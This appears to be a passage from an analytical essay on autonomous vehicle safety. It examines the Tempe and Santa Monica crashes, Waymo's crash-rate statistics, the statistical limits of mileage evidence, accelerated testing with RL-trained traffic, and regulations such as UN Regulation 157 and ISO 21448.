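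That answer does not explain every case. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished installing a software fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The violations may reveal a serious defect, but they are weak evidence about unexpected behaviour because a school bus with flashing lights is a foreseeable and clearly marked hazard.

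### Tempe, 2018

The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which a test car struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running experimental software from Uber, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, reconstructs what the software did.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), so she was about 110 metres away, and the car could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 m/s². But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched back and forth. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it often treated her as stationary or travelling along the lane when she was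 walking across it.

Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

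The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

The sensors located her in time despite the dark, so poor visibility does not explain the software's failure. The car was travelling just under the 45 mph limit and still had room to stop. The main technical problem was how the software represented human behaviour. Its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is common and easy to foresee. The crash shows the danger of leaving a behaviour out of a design, but it does not show that RL causes such omissions, because the NTSB's findings do not point to a policy trained by RL.

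### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside hit a nine-year-old girl during drop-off near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that she came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

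The official accounts differ on the SUV. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the US road-safety regulator's investigation, describes it as double-parked. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road, passing between it and the SUV in front. She came from the Waymo's left, and it struck her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path.

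Waymo's comparison with a human driver is mainly about reaction time. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the one who hits her at 6 mph rather than 14 mph started braking about a quarter of a second earlier. This is a real benefit, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the comparison puts the human in the same situation, presumably at the same 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have passed a line of stopped cars outside a school at that speed.

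A small difference in speed could have mattered. Under constant braking, the distance needed is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. In miles per hour,

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253, \qquad 15^2 = 225.$$

Braking equally hard from 15 mph would therefore have stopped the car in less distance than it took to slow from 17 mph to 6. This is a rough calculation, since Waymo's speeds are approximate and the girl would not have been in exactly the same place when a slower car arrived.

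The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments before. That is possible but not certain, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph and accelerating gently, at 1 m/s², would reach 17 mph in about 6 metres.

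Based on the published facts, the crash resulted from the child's movement being hidden and from the car's speed. One could foresee a child running into the road at that place and time, though not the exact moment. Waymo has not disclosed whether a learned policy, a map-based rule, or both set the speed.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to determine whether the car had exercised appropriate caution. It asked Waymo for the paths the software had predicted for nearby people, an explanation of the decisions that led to the collision, and an account of how Waymo's cars detect groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. As of early September, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and Reuters mentioned no outcome from NHTSA in its report on the school buses.

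### Crash rates and human drivers

Individual crashes cannot show how often a car avoids one, so researchers divide the number of crashes by the distance driven and compare that rate with human driving. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 170 million miles without a human driver, up to December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, 83 per cent fewer that set off an airbag, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury.

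Waymo calculated these figures itself. It told the US Senate that its methods were peer-reviewed, and journals have published earlier versions of the analysis by its own researchers. One covered 56 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. Peer review checks the method, but the choice of human benchmark still matters, because an average that includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers is easier to beat than the record of sober, attentive drivers.

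Minor crashes are difficult to compare because people often don't report them. Waymo says that 43 per cent of its reported collisions changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and that it cannot estimate with much certainty how often people have such collisions. This is a good reason to compare injuries and airbag deployments instead.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) used a dashboard that UC Berkeley researchers compiled from government data. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The fleet was growing, so the increase does not show that the cars became less safe. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026, and more than 80 per cent caused no apparent injury.

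Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so they capture unexpected behaviour that the car failed to handle, including conflicts that someone else started. The figures are encouraging evidence that the whole system copes with many of the mistakes people make around it. But they also include crashes that no policy could have prevented, such as some in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car. Other crashes of that kind may still be relevant, because a car that stops where people don't expect it to can make a collision more likely.

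*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles of autonomous driving. It found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than a benchmark based on human drivers. Liability claims come closer to measuring how often the car causes harm than how well it avoids harm that others start.

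Neither measure gives the proportion of conflicts started by others that the car resolved safely, which would be the most useful number here. To calculate it, researchers would need to agree on what counts as a conflict and count those that did not end in a crash. A low crash rate is evidence of generalisation only if it comes from the car handling strange behaviour well. It could also come from the car driving in places and ways in which such behaviour seldom threatens it, which also makes people safer.

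### How much driving is enough?

Suppose a car drives $n$ kilometres without a certain kind of crash. If such crashes happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 0.05:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

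By the statistical *rule of three*, a million kilometres without a crash rules out crash rates above about 3 per million kilometres, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

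Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles is no longer far short of that, but it includes fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times mentions three, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Counting three crashes instead of none, regardless of fault, changes the 3 in the formula to 7.75. The upper limit over 200 million miles is then 3.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate of deaths. This does not show that the cars are more dangerous than people, because fatal crashes are still too rare to tell. Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to compare.

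The limits are much weaker for a single kind of unexpected behaviour. If a car encounters a behaviour once in 10 million kilometres, a fleet that has driven 320 million kilometres has encountered it about 32 times. Even if the cars handled it safely every time, the probability of failure could be as high as 9 per cent per encounter. The fleet's record provides no evidence about how the cars would handle a behaviour they have never encountered.

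The rule also assumes the rate stays constant, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new cities. Miles driven by an old version count towards a new one only if there is reason to think the new one is no worse in the same conditions. People may also change how they behave around the cars.

### Making rare events common in a test

Accelerated testing reduces the test distance needed by making dangerous behaviour more frequent, then correcting the result for the higher frequency. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, in *Nature*. They built a model of ordinary traffic from recorded human driving, then used RL to train the surrounding vehicles when to behave dangerously and which manoeuvre to choose.

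The researchers removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined up the safety-critical ones to help these vehicles learn from rare events. This applies the idea in Liu and Feng's analysis of rarity. They then tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, one motorway and one urban. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

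Unlike adversarial training, which uses hostile drivers to improve a policy, this method uses them to estimate how often the policy would crash in normal traffic. Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of a behaviour $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. Each crash counts for less if the test made the behaviour that led to it more common.

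Suppose drivers cut in dangerously in 1 encounter out of 10,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. In natural traffic, testers would need about 10 million encounters to observe 100 crashes. If they make half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, they need about 2,000. Weighting each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 then gives the correct rate of 1 crash in 100,000 encounters.

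The correction depends entirely on $p(x)$. If drivers really cut in once in 1,000 encounters, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more test runs won't reveal the error. If the traffic model gives a behaviour zero probability, it has zero weight in the estimate, even if it would make the car crash every time. Accelerated testing can therefore measure the risk from rare behaviour in the model with much less driving than road tests need, but it misses behaviour outside the model, as does training in that traffic.

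### Foreseeable behaviour in technical rules

Regulators do not ask for proof that a car will never crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-type roads, requires that an active system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For some manoeuvres it turns this phrase into numbers. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision at the moment it enters the lane exceeds

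$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the other driver cuts in closer than that, this requirement no longer obliges the system to avoid the collision.

Such a formula gives designers and courts something definite to test, but it covers only the manoeuvre it was written for. In the regulation's pedestrian test, for example, someone crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. The girl in Santa Monica was running and hidden from view, on a kind of road the regulation does not cover.

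ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A sensor may work as designed and still miss someone, or a policy may behave as trained and still misjudge another driver. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Engineers test the known hazards directly and change the design where necessary. They look for unknown hazards with methods such as long road trials and randomised simulation, and must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

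The standard therefore allows for situations that designers have not thought of, but it gives them no way to measure how much they have missed. In Tempe, a review that compared the software's assumptions with ordinary pedestrian behaviour could have revealed the omission before anyone drove the car. It is harder for such a review to identify the case of a driver who slows down, looks up from her phone and accelerates, because each action is normal on its own.

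Learned systems also fit poorly with rules written for particular manoeuvres. Tesla says FSD (Supervised) is incompatible with parts of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, partly because its network chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation rather than by fixed rules. Tesla has a commercial interest in this argument, but the difficulty is real, because passing a fixed set of tests is limited evidence of how a neural network will drive. A small change in another driver's behaviour can change its response.

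The UN's vehicle-regulation forum moved towards a broader assessment in its 2024 guidelines, which were written as a basis for general rules on automated driving. Under these guidelines, the manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and assessors audit how the company manages safety. They also test the car on tracks and public roads. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the fleet and report safety problems.

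Monitoring is the part of this approach best suited to behaviour nobody anticipated, because it does not require listing such behaviour in advance. It works only if companies record near misses as well as crashes, and if investigators can find out what the software predicted and why it acted as it did. Its drawback is that the first people to encounter an unknown hazard do so on a public road.
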